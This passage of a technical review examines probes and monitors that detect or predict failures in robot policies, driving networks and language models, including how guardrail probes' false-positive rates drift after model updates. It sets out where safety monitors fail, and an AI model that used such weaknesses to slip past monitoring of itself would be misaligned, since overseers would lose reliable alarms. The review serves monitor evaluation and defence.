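A breakdown of one group of tasks suggests that ProbeAct may also cause failures. Of the 2,591 tasks, the unmodified policy and ProbeAct both completed 1,643, ProbeAct alone completed another 151, and neither completed 724. The breakdown doesn't account for the other 73. If only the unmodified policy completed those, ProbeAct's net gain is 78 tasks, not 151.

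The gain is also only weak evidence that the policy knew where the object was. The barrier formula includes the place where the arm failed before, but not the probe's estimate of the object's position. The barrier keeps the arm away from its old target, and the policy has to find the new one. The published results include no version of ProbeAct without the probe, so they don't show how much the probe adds to a simple rule against returning to the place where the arm failed.

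### Whether the policy could have used the position

Fan Zhang and colleagues trained the probe on 50,000 sets of activations labelled with the objects' true positions from the simulator. The probe has four hidden layers and nearly five million weights, so it could learn to work out a position from general visual features, as a separate object detector would, even if the policy never computes that position in a form it can act on. Zhang and colleagues report no control task and no comparison with the same probe trained on the raw images. The result therefore shows that the position can be decoded from the activations, but not that the policy used it or could have used it without further training.

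*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that a probe's accuracy does not reveal whether an activation represents a robot policy's estimate of its situation, such as the angle of the wrist, or directly represents a command. Editing an estimate makes the arm move against the edit, because the policy corrects for an error that does not exist. A repair that treats the estimate as a command could therefore push the arm the wrong way. For a similar reason, *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) combines a causal test with a measure of how far the activations shift, to separate policies whose activations do not shift when the instruction changes from policies whose activations shift but whose action component uses only part of the shift.

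*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether a model uses the information in its internal state. The study tested π0.5, a later relative of π0, after moving the object named in the instruction. Attention from the object's name shifted to the object's new position in the image, but the arm usually went to the old position.

The instruction can affect π0.5's movements by two routes. The words can change the image activations that the action component reads, or the action component can read the words directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn and counted how often the gripper first closed on the moved object.

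| Condition | Reaches to the moved object, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

Blocking the route through the image made a difference, so the policy was using the object's new position. But the direct route usually overrode that information and pulled the arm to the place associated with the words in training. When the object stayed in its usual place, the policy still reached it 199 times out of 200 with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the conflict.

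Their repair leaves the weights unchanged. The policy generates a movement by repeatedly adjusting random noise, and $v$ is the adjustment it predicts at each step. If $v_g$ is the change in $v$ due to the route through the image and $v_d$ the change due to the direct route, the repaired policy uses

$$\tilde v = v + 5v_g - v_d$$

On a benchmark with moved objects, the share of correct reaches rose from 22.0% to 52.6%, and task success rose from 16.6% to 40.8%. Success on the original tasks fell slightly, from 96.7% to 95.2%. The researchers chose the factor of 5 using some of the evaluation's starting positions, which may slightly inflate the measured gains.

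The repair did not help with the barbecue sauce. The policy's attention showed little preference for that bottle when the instruction named it, so there was no reliable signal to amplify. This failure looks like the others from the outside, but fixing it probably requires better perception.

These results do not carry over to ProbeAct's model, OpenVLA-OFT. Qing Zhang and colleagues found that it tends to repeat the movement that belongs to the scene, regardless of the instruction. They did not run the blocking test on it, so we still don't know whether it ever uses the position that Fan Zhang and colleagues decoded.

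### Legible failures in language models

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) uses a task in which the input always contains the answer. Each prompt paired eight nouns with eight action words at random, followed by 64 random tokens, and the model then had to give the action paired with one of the nouns. The pairs changed every time, so a model could not have learned the answers in training. A *legible failure* is a case where the model gives the wrong action even though a linear probe can recover the right one from its activations.

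The first test covered 16 public language models with 410 million to 14 billion parameters. Two models made too few errors for a reliable estimate. In the other 14, the probe found the right action in 32% of the model's errors on average, compared with 12.5% for a random choice among the eight actions. The rate ranged from 8% to 65%, and in most models the probe missed the right action in more than half of the errors. A second test kept the eight pairs fixed and changed only the noun in the question. The probe's choice followed the question far more often than chance, so it wasn't simply picking the latest action in the prompt.

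To detect errors, Ravulapalli and colleagues use the probe's confidence as a score and make it negative when the probe and the model disagree. If the probe is 90% confident in a different answer, the score is −0.9, a strong sign of an error. This score's AUROC was 0.079 higher than that of the model's own confidence, but its advantage over entropy, another output-only measure, was too small to distinguish from zero. The probe's confidence without the comparison to the model's answer added almost nothing, because the probe can have high confidence in the right answer while the model gives a wrong one.

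They then froze the probes of six models and changed the prompts. The averages in the table follow from their results for each model.

| Change since the probe was fitted | Average AUROC advantage over the model's confidence | Models with an advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.120 | 6 of 6 |
| New nouns and actions | 0.110 | 6 of 6 |
| New filler text | 0.104 | 6 of 6 |
| Different amount of filler | 0.086 | 6 of 6 |
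| New words and new filler text | 0.074 | 5 of 6 |
| New filler text and a different amount | 0.073 | 5 of 6 |

Across the three single changes, the probe's average advantage over the model's confidence was 0.100, with a 95% interval of 0.065 to 0.136. The average advantage was smaller when two changes occurred together, and in OLMoE-1B-7B the probe did worse than the model's confidence by 0.081 and 0.149. That model also had the smallest advantage before any change (0.018), so an operator might be able to spot risky cases from ordinary data.

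### Repairing the answer

The same disagreement can trigger a repair. Let $e$ be the model's answer, $\hat c$ the probe's answer, and $\mu_e$ and $\mu_{\hat c}$ the average activations for those two answers in the training data. The repair changes the activation vector $h$ at the read site to

$$h + 0.5\,\|h\|\,\frac{\mu_{\hat c} - \mu_e}{\|\mu_{\hat c} - \mu_e\|}$$

and runs the remaining layers. If the probe and the model agree, nothing changes. Giulianelli and colleagues needed the correct answer to adjust their LSTM, while this method needs only the probe's prediction.

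On a version of the task with six pairs and more filler, the repair raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 16.8 percentage points on average. Pythia-1.4B improved from 32.3% to 75.2%, while the most accurate model, Qwen2.5-14B, gained less than one point.

| Change to the activations | Errors repaired, range over eight models |
|---|---|
| Towards the probe's answer | 10–67% |
| Same size, random direction | 2–18% |
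| Towards the correct answer | 18–100% |
| Towards the correct answer, at the final layer | 99–100% |

The random changes repaired far fewer errors, so the effect does not come just from disturbing the model. The LSTM study had not ruled out that possibility. The third row shows the best possible result at the chosen read site. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, even the correct answer repaired only 18% of errors, so this site has little control over the output. The last row confirms that the code works.

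The repair can turn a right answer into a wrong one when the probe is mistaken, and it preserved between 64% and 97% of the answers that had been correct. It also depends on choosing the read site and strength for each model. In a separate test with a fixed site, it repaired at most 19% of errors in four small models.

The experiment's support for the idea of unused knowledge is debatable. The change to the activation vector is half as large as the vector and pushes the model towards the probe's answer. Printing that answer directly might have raised accuracy as much. The result shows that the probe is often right when the model is wrong and that the chosen layer can influence the output, but not why the model failed to use the information by itself.

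The task may also be unusually favourable. When a later line in the prompt changed one of the pairs, the probe's accuracy on errors fell nearly to chance among the listed actions. A recurrent model constantly has to make such updates. Ravulapalli and colleagues also cite two studies, one on hallucinations and one on a clinical task, in which probes detected errors but changes to the activations failed to correct them.

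### A concept layer in a self-driving car

The case closest to a product on the road is the Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, which researchers from MIT and the self-driving company Motional installed in a test car. The preprint *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) first described it, and *Nature* published the study in September 2026. The car used an earlier, experimental version of Motional's planner, which had notable gaps, according to Tomov's *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026).

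CW-Net sits inside the planner and converts the planner's activations into concepts such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle". The final part of the planner must base its decision on those concepts, and a display shows them to the driver. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* reports that the training data contained 130 million labelled scenes.

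In the preprint, Kenny and colleagues kept the planner's encoders and trajectory generator frozen, but replaced the final reward layer, which scores the possible trajectories, with a newly trained one. CW-Net therefore changes the part of the model that makes the decision, whereas a probe only reads the model's internal state. MIT AeroAstro describes the original model as unaltered, but this can be true only of the frozen parts.

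This design has a clear advantage over a probe because the displayed concepts determine the modified planner's choice. We can be less certain that the original planner would have stopped for the same reason. Tomov reports that driving performance differed by less than 1%, but two planners can score alike and still make a particular stop for different reasons.

In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the cause. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that did not exist. Perception had failed, and the decision to stop was reasonable given that error.

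In another test the car always stopped for a cyclist, so the planner appeared to be working. The concepts showed that the planner was not taking the cyclist into account. It had chosen a trajectory that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system had braked. The two accounts differ on the cause. MIT AeroAstro attributes the error to a model that was not properly configured to detect the cyclist, whereas Tomov writes that the car detected the cyclist properly but the planner did not use this in its decision.

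After seeing the concepts, the safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist and, according to MIT AeroAstro, predicted the car's behaviour in surprising situations more accurately. The preprint also includes an online study with 120 people. MIT AeroAstro reports that participants' predictions improved significantly in online simulations based on real drives in Las Vegas, but does not say by how much. According to the preprint, the in-car tests took place on a closed course or private lot, although Tomov also mentions public roads. The in-car tests produced only a few instructive incidents, so the online results are stronger evidence that the concepts help people anticipate the car, although the online participants did not have to decide in time whether to brake.

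## Predicting a failure and setting an alarm

The safety driver in the CW-Net tests could look at the concepts on the display and judge whether to worry. For a monitor that runs unattended, the designer must decide how high the score has to go and how long it must stay there to trigger an alarm, and how early a warning must come to be useful. AUROC depends on none of these choices, so a monitor can have a high AUROC and still be unusable as an alarm.

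### From a score to an alarm

An early-warning monitor needs a *failure window*, the stretch of time before a failure in which a warning counts as correct. If the failure happens at step $t_f$ and the window is $K$ steps long, the label for step $t$ is

$$y_t = 1 \ \text{ if } \ t_f - K \le t \le t_f, \qquad y_t = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

Investigators often exclude the steps just before the window because it is unclear whether the trouble has started by then. For example, with $K = 20$ and a failure at step 300, steps 280 to 300 might be labeled positive, steps before 240 labeled negative, and steps 240 to 279 excluded.

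The window depends on when the failure happened, which can be hard to define. A dropped cup has a clear failure time, but an arm that hovers over the wrong shelf for a minute does not. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) therefore checks how its early-detection score changes when the failure time moves one or two seconds later, without retraining.

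Many robot datasets record only whether a whole run succeeded. The simplest solution is to label every step of a failed run as a failure, including the steps when everything was going well. Park, Li and colleagues object in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* that this obscures signals confined to a short part of the run.

Once the labels exist, the investigator fits a probe to predict them and runs it on *clean* recordings, made under ordinary conditions. The alarm threshold can be a high percentile of the probe's scores on these recordings. The investigator may also require several crossings in a row, so that brief spikes don't set off the alarm, and may silence the alarm for a while after each warning.

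If the alarm goes off at step $t_a$ and the failure happens at step $t_f$, the alarm's *lead time* is $t_f - t_a$. At 20 steps a second, a lead time of 10 steps gives a driver half a second, which is too little to take the wheel but might be enough for an automatic brake. Lead time means little without the false-alarm rate, because an alarm that goes off at the first step of every run has the longest possible lead time but doesn't distinguish runs that fail from runs that don't.

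### An early-warning experiment with OpenVLA

An experiment from June 2026, revised in August, covers most of this sequence on the robot policy OpenVLA, which is not recurrent. The researchers froze its weights and used a hook to record one feedforward layer's activation at every step, for layers 8, 10 and 16.

They ran five simulated tasks from LIBERO-10, a benchmark of long manipulation tasks, 20 times each under every condition. OpenVLA completed 57 of 100 episodes with normal camera images and 17 of 100 when a black rectangle covered part of the image.

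A program recorded the failure times by looking for a gripper closing on the wrong object, a dropped object, or an arm that had hardly approached its target over 25 steps. If it found none of these in a failed episode, it recorded the end of the episode as the failure time. Nobody had checked these times by hand.

The researchers fitted two monitors. The first scored each step by its position along the direction from the average activation of successful episodes to that of failed ones. The second was a logistic probe trained on the steps shortly before failure. The researchers acknowledge that they fitted the probe with a 20-step window but evaluated it with a 15-step one. The table gives the results for episodes with the black rectangle. AUROC here measures how well a monitor separates steps inside the failure window from other steps of failed episodes.

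| Monitor | Layer | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic probe | 8 | 0.952 | 0.229 |
| Logistic probe | 10 | 0.801 | 0.092 |
| Logistic probe | 16 | 0.972 | 0.352 |
| Difference of averages | 8 | 0.666 | 0.062 |
| Difference of averages | 10 | 0.585 | 0.035 |
| Difference of averages | 16 | 0.654 | 0.057 |

For comparison, the researchers built a monitor that used no activations. It gave the policy several slightly shifted copies of each camera image and measured how much the resulting actions differed. Its AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing.

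AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve. *Precision* is the share of flagged steps that lie in the failure window, and AUPRC averages it as the threshold falls and the monitor catches more of the window. Random guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of steps in the window, which would be about 0.04 for 15 steps in an episode of 400. The layer-16 probe's 0.352 is far higher, but on average about two in three flagged steps were still outside the window, which the AUROC of 0.972 does not reflect.

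The researchers then applied the same probe, without refitting it, to episodes with a jittering camera image. Its AUROC on failed episodes was 0.689. They take this as evidence that the probe was not just detecting the black rectangle, but caution that it may have picked up general image quality or progress through the task.

Progress through the task is a serious possible confound. If an episode fails by running out of time, its failure window is its last steps, and a step counter would rank those above all the others. Shuffling the labels among steps at the same position, as in the earlier study of chain-of-thought states, would show how much of the 0.972 depends on step position.

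### Warnings on clean episodes

The researchers turned the score into an alarm by setting a threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from a clean run. A warning required two consecutive crossings, lasted three steps, and could not recur for another five steps. With the layer-16 probe, the alarm averaged 3.32 warnings per clean episode and was active on 2.63% of steps.

The two figures imply that an episode lasted about 380 steps. If each step independently had a 5% chance of crossing the threshold, it would take 420 steps on average to get two crossings in a row, so the alarm would go off less than once per episode. The observed rate was almost four times higher than that. Neighbouring steps have similar scores, so one crossing is likely to be followed by another, and requiring two in a row removes far fewer false alarms than it would if the steps were independent.

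The "clean" episodes had normal images, but OpenVLA still failed 43 of the 100, so some of the warnings may have been correct. The researchers also set the threshold using the same episodes in which they counted the warnings, so new episodes could produce more warnings or fewer.

The researchers also tried simple responses to a warning, such as sending the robot a dummy action. In the black-rectangle condition, warnings from the layer-16 probe then had a lead time of 182, apparently in steps. However, the alarm went off ten times per episode, and the first of ten warnings will usually come long before the end. Responding to a warning also changes the rest of the episode, so this lead time does not show how early a passive monitor would have warned.

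### Why this is not yet prediction

The simulator's resets are deterministic, so two runs with the same task, seed and starting state begin with the objects and the arm in the same positions. The episodes used to fit the probe had the same tasks, resets and seed as those used to evaluate it. A probe could therefore score well partly by identifying scenes that appeared in failed episodes during fitting.

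A proper test would hold out starting states or seeds, and ideally whole tasks. Splitting the data by whole episodes isn't enough, because a second episode can recreate the first. The researchers describe the result as retrospective separability, meaning that in recorded episodes from these scenes, a linear probe can distinguish activations shortly before failure from other activations. The experiment doesn't show how well the probe would predict failure in an episode that starts from a new arrangement of objects.

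It also covers a single model checkpoint, five tasks and one seed, all in simulation. Action disagreement did poorly, but a monitor that used the camera images or a better measure of the actions might have done as well as the probe.

### Why rare failures need a very low false-positive rate

Suppose a driving model runs at 20 steps a second, and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of ordinary steps. An hour contains 72,000 steps, so the monitor raises 72 false flags an hour. If the model fails once every ten hours, even a monitor that catches every failure will raise about 720 false flags for each real one.

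Counting consecutive flags as one event can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. If false flags come in runs of 12, the 72 flags an hour become six events, or 60 per failure. If they occur independently, grouping barely reduces the number, because two false flags are rarely consecutive.

Requiring two flags in a row has the opposite pattern:

| False flags | Single flags per failure | After grouping | If two in a row are required |
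|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 720 | about 719 | 0.72 |
| In runs of 12 | 720 | 60 | 60 |

The same false-positive rate per step can therefore mean either less than one false alarm per failure or 60. To find out which, the investigator has to replay long clean recordings through the complete alarm, including its rules for repeated crossings and pauses, and count the warnings. The OpenVLA results suggest that the second row is closer to practice.

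A stricter rule can remove false events even when flags come in runs. Requiring 20 consecutive flags would remove every false event in the second row, but it would delay each warning by about a second and miss any failure whose signal was shorter than that.

Suppose the operator will accept one false alarm per real failure, or 0.1 an hour. With runs of 12, the monitor may then flag only about 0.0017% of ordinary steps. If $T$ hours of clean recording contain no false alarms, and false alarms occur independently of one another, the 95% upper limit on the hourly rate is about $3/T$. Showing that the monitor meets the target therefore takes 30 hours of clean driving without a false alarm, and most robot benchmarks are much too short for that.

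### SAFE on tasks left out of training

*SAFE* (2025) describes a failure detector for vision-language-action models. Its developers tested it on tasks absent from its training data, which is a better guide to how it would perform in use. At each step, the detector uses a single vector $e_t$ that combines activations from the policy's final layer. It has two versions, both trained on successful and failed runs. The labels apply to whole runs, a practice that Park and colleagues criticise.

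One version is itself an LSTM, so the monitor has a recurrent memory although the policy does not. The other uses a small network $g$, known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP), to score each step and adds up the results:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

This score can only grow, so a long run can reach a higher total than a short one even if its steps look no worse. Failed runs often last until time runs out. A fair comparison therefore needs failed and successful runs of the same length, or a check on how well length alone predicts failure.

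The researchers held out three of the ten LIBERO-10 tasks. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that imitates two real robot set-ups, they held out one of four tasks for each robot. They repeated this with three random choices of held-out tasks. The table gives AUROC on the held-out tasks, computed from each run's highest score.

| Policy and benchmark | SAFE, MLP | SAFE, LSTM | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
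| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.725 | 0.695 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.804 | 0.845 | 0.853 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.752 |
| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.848 | 0.801 | 0.747 |
| Average | 0.780 | 0.770 | 0.739 |

On average, the better version of SAFE beat the best single alternative by about four points. Most of that lead comes from SimplerEnv, where each test used a single held-out task per robot. In the second and third rows, methods based only on sampled actions did slightly better than either version of SAFE. Those methods need ten action samples at every step, which slowed π0 by about half and more than doubled the running time of π0-FAST. SAFE takes less than a millisecond.

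The 0.735 for OpenVLA is not directly comparable to the 0.972 from the early-warning experiment, because the first comes from ranking whole runs on new tasks and the second from ranking steps within failed runs on familiar ones. But a probe on OpenVLA would probably score closer to 0.735 outside its training scenes.

The researchers also tested a version of π0-FAST on a real arm, using 13 tasks, three of them held out. Each task had 30 successful and 30 failed runs. The MLP detector had the highest AUROC, and the LSTM did about as well as the best alternative. Having equal numbers of successes and failures makes AUROC easier to measure, but it doesn't show how often a deployed arm would raise a false alarm.

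To measure speed, *SAFE* reports when in the run the alarm first goes off, averaged over failed runs, with undetected failures counted as 1. The researchers also marked by hand when each failure occurred, and conclude that the detector can potentially go off before it. In their examples from the real arm, however, the alarm goes off after the policy has frozen or the object has slipped from the gripper. An alarm that late doesn't predict the failure, though it can still stop the robot from doing further damage.

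### Detecting failures without examples of failure

Collecting 30 failures per task may be impossible for a car or a well-tested arm. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduces FAIL-Detect, which trains only on successful runs, so it outputs a novelty score. Its main input is the policy's observation $O_t$, which combines the robot's joint state with image features from the policy's own encoder. It does not use activations from the later layers that determine the movement.

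Their most successful score trains a network $f$ to turn ordinary observations into random noise with a standard bell-curve distribution. For a new observation it computes

$$Z_t = O_t + f(O_t, 0), \qquad s_t = \|Z_t\|^2$$

An ordinary observation gives a $Z_t$ of typical size, and an unfamiliar one tends to give a larger $Z_t$.

Xu and colleagues tested this and other scores on four simulated tasks, some with the camera raised by 10 cm partway through, and on two real tasks in which a two-armed robot folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of failures the alarm catches and the share of successful runs it does not interrupt. With the best score chosen for each condition, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These averages somewhat overstate the accuracy a user could expect, because a user has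 to choose one score in advance. A balanced accuracy of 76% could mean that the alarm catches 76% of failures and interrupts 24% of successful runs.

Some of the real-robot results depend on very few failures. In one version of the spill test, the 20 test runs contained only two failures, so the measured detection rate had to be 0%, 50% or 100%.

Xu and colleagues call a detection time practical if the alarm usually goes off before a successful run would have ended. Meeting this standard shows that the monitor is faster than waiting for a timeout, but not that it warns before the failure. In several of their illustrated examples, the alarm goes off as an object slips or a fold goes wrong.

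### Diagnosis at the moment of the alarm

An alarm is more useful if it also identifies the kind of failure. The calibrated-probing study tested whether its probe could do this when it first raised an alarm. For types of skill in the training data, the probe's top prediction was correct 42.3% of the time, and the correct answer was among its top three predictions 74.6% of the time. For skills left out of training, these figures fell to 32.2% and 63.2%. On a real robot, the top prediction was correct 61.5% of the time on unseen tasks, but with a spread of 44 points, that figure is too uncertain to be useful.

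In a 2026 workshop study, *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Yang and Mokalla looked for failure signals that a person could interpret. They recorded activations and attention weights in π0.5 during LIBERO tasks and fitted probes for the arm's direction of movement and the gripper's state. They then summarised each episode, for example by how confident the direction probe was, and tested which summaries were related to failure.

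The direction probe's confidence was the strongest signal. Summaries of attention to the image were also predictive, and the gripper probes were weaker. A control using probes trained on random labels suggested that the signal works only when the labels describe real movement. The direction probe's confidence is therefore easier to interpret than a failure score, because low confidence points to a policy whose planned movement is hard to read. Because the features describe whole episodes, the study ranks episodes but does not measure lead time.

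### Conformal thresholds

SAFE and FAIL-Detect both set their thresholds by *conformal prediction*, a method that limits false alarms without assuming any particular distribution of scores. In its simplest form, the investigator runs the monitor on $n$ successful runs and records the highest score $M_i$ in each. For a tolerated false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold $q$ is the $k$-th smallest of these maxima, with

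$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

With 99 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 95. The guarantee requires a new successful run to be *exchangeable* with the calibration runs, meaning that every ordering of the $n + 1$ runs is equally likely. The new run's maximum is then equally likely to take any rank among the $n + 1$ maxima, so it exceeds $q$ with probability at most 5%.

One fixed threshold can be too loose for quiet parts of a task. FAIL-Detect and SAFE therefore let it vary with time:

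$$q_t = \mu_t + h\,r_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at step $t$, and $r_t$ allows for how much scores normally vary at that step. The investigator finds the largest deviation in each run of a second set of successful runs and uses these values to choose $h$. The guarantee still covers the whole run.

The guarantee only limits how often the alarm goes off on successful runs. It sets no minimum for the share of failures caught, so an alarm that never goes off satisfies it. Setting $\alpha = 0.05$ also doesn't mean that 95% of alarms are right. If 10 runs in 1,000 fail and the monitor catches 8 of them, it may also raise about 50 false alarms on the 990 successful runs, in which case only about 14% of its alarms are right.

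Small calibration sets weaken the method further. With fewer than 19 runs, $k$ is larger than $n$ when $\alpha = 0.05$, so no finite threshold can give the 95% guarantee. Some of Xu and colleagues' real-robot tests had only 12 to 14 runs for setting the width of the band. With 14 runs, even using the highest score as the threshold would guarantee only $14/15$, or 93.3%. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. With exactly 19 runs, there is a 13.5% chance ($0.9^{19}$) that the chosen threshold causes false alarms on more than 10% of successful runs.

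### Correlated steps and changed conditions

Correlation between the steps of a run is not a problem if the investigator counts each run as one example, but applying the formula to individual steps is a mistake. Twenty runs of 380 steps provide 7,600 scores but only 20 examples, and a threshold that 5% of steps exceed can easily trigger an alarm in most runs. The OpenVLA alarm used a per-step threshold like this (with no claim of a conformal guarantee), which helps explain its three warnings per clean episode.

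The log of a voice activity detector that listens all day doesn't divide naturally into runs. An investigator could cut it into ten-minute blocks, but neighbouring blocks share a speaker and background noise, and the recurrent state carries over from one to the next. Separate calls, with the product's usual reset between them, come closer to meeting the guarantee's conditions.

The rate is harder to guarantee when conditions change. SAFE sets its thresholds using tasks the detector saw in training, then applies them to new tasks. Runs of a new task are not exchangeable with runs of an old one, so the guarantee no longer applies. The rate may still hold approximately, but this has to be tested.

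Xu and colleagues found a case where it clearly did not hold. In simulation, thresholds from normal conditions still worked after the camera moved. On the real robot, they began some towel-folding runs with a crumpled towel and an unfamiliar spatula nearby, and some cleaning runs with a towel in a new colour. With thresholds from normal conditions, most of the scores they tried did worse, and some raised an alarm on nearly every run, including the successful ones.

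The researchers suggest that successful runs in the new conditions were often slow or jerky and perhaps should count as failures. That may be right for some tasks, but evaluators should decide this before they see the alarms, because relabelling flagged successes as failures raises any monitor's measured accuracy. Their other remedy was to recalibrate on successful runs from the new conditions. This can restore the guarantee, but the alarm can't be trusted until someone notices the change and collects enough of these runs.

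### When the vendor updates the model

A vendor can also change the conditions by shipping new weights, which means the probe receives activations from a different model even if the inputs stay the same. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) measured what happens to an alarm when its operator doesn't adjust it after such an update.

They tested probes that flag harmful prompts in transformer language models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then ran the same probe and threshold on the updated model. They did this for 16 pairs of publicly released models, using two datasets for two of the pairs, which gave 18 comparisons.

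The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. The table shows some of the results.

| Update | False-positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
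| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Tulu-3-8B, last training step | 0.9 | 82.8% → 81.4% | 0.987 → 0.987 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table averages the ratio over many random splits of the prompts, which gives 17.4 instead of 15.) The failure in the last row is more dangerous because the alarm flagged about half as many harmful prompts as before, and an operator who saw fewer alarms might have taken this for good news.

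AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same while an alarm with a fixed threshold flags many more harmless prompts. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to the score of every prompt, harmless or harmful, the same threshold flags about 15% of the harmless ones, but AUROC doesn't change because the order is the same.

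Such a shift would affect rare-event alarms even more. In the same example, a threshold that flags 0.1% of clean steps would flag about 3.7% after the update, so the driving monitor's 72 false flags an hour would become more than 2,600. Shire and Kim's results are consistent with this, since the false-positive rate doubled in only five comparisons when the target was 5%, fewer than at 1%.

The damage appeared in eight of nine cases in the group made up mostly of updates from a base model to an instruction-following one, and in three of nine in the group of later updates. But the groups also differed in prompt format, so the kind of update may not be the reason. Shire and Kim chose the doubling and halving limits after seeing some of the results.

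### Setting the threshold again

Most of the change in the false-positive rate came from changes in the mean and spread of the scores on harmless prompts, so operators can test for it with little compute. They can run stored harmless prompts through the updated model, compare the mean and standard deviation of the scores with the old values, and estimate the new false-positive rate from a bell curve. On 156 combinations of update and layer, this check flagged 91.8% of the damaged cases and cleared 89.8% of the others. A check for large drops in AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the damaged cases.

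To repair the alarm, Shire and Kim scored 1,000 stored harmless prompts with the updated model and set a new 1% threshold. In all nine comparisons in the first group, this brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The operator needs access to the new model's activations and a stored set of harmless prompts that still resembles ordinary use, but no new labels.

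Recalibrating the threshold on unlabelled live traffic is riskier than using stored harmless prompts. One method kept the threshold at the same rank among the traffic's scores, which worked when 1% of the traffic was harmful both before and after the update. When that share rose to 5%, the harmful prompts pushed the threshold up, and the probe caught only 20.5% to 32% of them. A monitor for robot failures could lose sensitivity in the same way if failures became more common while the operator was recalibrating it.

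Resetting the threshold restores the false-positive rate but does not necessarily restore detection. After the first update in the table, the probe with its threshold reset flagged 35.1% of harmful prompts, down from 39.6% on the old model. The operator needs labelled harmful prompts to measure such a loss, or labelled failures for a failure monitor.

The operator of a recurrent model should store the inputs of clean runs and replay them through the new model after an update. Storing the states instead would not work, because they came from the old weights. If the vendor has retrained the model from scratch or changed the size of its state, the operator has to fit a new probe, which again requires labelled examples.

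## Whether the state tells more than inputs and outputs do

Maintaining an internal monitor through a vendor's updates is worthwhile only if the monitor performs better than one that reads just the logged inputs and outputs.

### Comparing monitors fairly

A probe on activations can catch fewer failures than a monitor on inputs and outputs and still be worth adding to it. Suppose a system fails ten times, and the monitor catches eight failures while the probe catches five. If those five include the two that the monitor missed, the monitor and probe together catch all ten. If all five are among the eight, the probe adds nothing. The separate scores are the same in both cases, so the investigator has to compare a monitor that uses inputs, outputs and activations with one that uses only inputs and outputs.

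Everything else should stay the same, including the recordings, the failure labels, the type of classifier and the training procedure. The difference between the two monitors' scores also needs a confidence interval, which researchers usually get from a *bootstrap*. They draw scenes at random from the test set, allowing repeats, until they have as many scenes as the test set contains. They then score both monitors on that sample and subtract one score from the other. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. They draw whole scenes rather than single frames because neighbouring frames are too alike to count as independent evidence.

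### An audit of lane maps

Advani, Hogale and Kumar (September 2026) made this comparison for two driving networks in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*. One, LaneSegNet, turns images from seven cameras into a map of the lanes around the car. The researchers froze the network and tried to predict in which frames its map would be inaccurate. They paired each predicted lane with a real one if the two were close enough, and counted a frame as a failure if the average gap between paired lines was more than 0.5 m. This definition ignores lanes that the network missed or invented.

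The output monitor read 167 numbers computed from the predicted lanes, such as their confidences, lengths, curvatures and distances from possible duplicates. The other monitors read summaries of the image features and of the *bird's-eye-view* features, which represent the scene from above.

| What the monitor reads | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Bird's-eye-view features, as a novelty score | 0.729 |
| Image and bird's-eye-view features, as a trained probe | 0.780 |
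| Predicted lanes | 0.825 |
| Predicted lanes and both kinds of features | 0.811 |

Adding the features to the output monitor changed its AUROC by −0.0135, with a 95% interval from −0.0347 to 0.0080. Without this result, the first two rows could have made the probe look successful.

A single training run can be unlucky, so the researchers repeated the comparison with five random seeds, and the average change was +0.0061 (−0.0158 to 0.0273). They also trained the two monitors separately and combined their scores, which gave +0.0069 (−0.0021 to 0.0151). If a car had rejected the 20% of frames scored as riskiest, 32.78% of the remaining frames would have been failures with the combined score and 32.86% with the output monitor alone.

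These intervals rule out a large gain on this task but not a small one. The five-seed interval includes a gain of 0.027, and this audit could not have detected gains as small as CANARY's on image classifiers, which averaged below 0.01.

### An audit of planned paths

The other network, the VAD planner, uses camera images to plan a car's path for the next three seconds. The researchers tested it on 5,119 frames from 150 scenes in nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. They counted a frame as a failure if the planned path was on average more than 2 m from the human driver's path.

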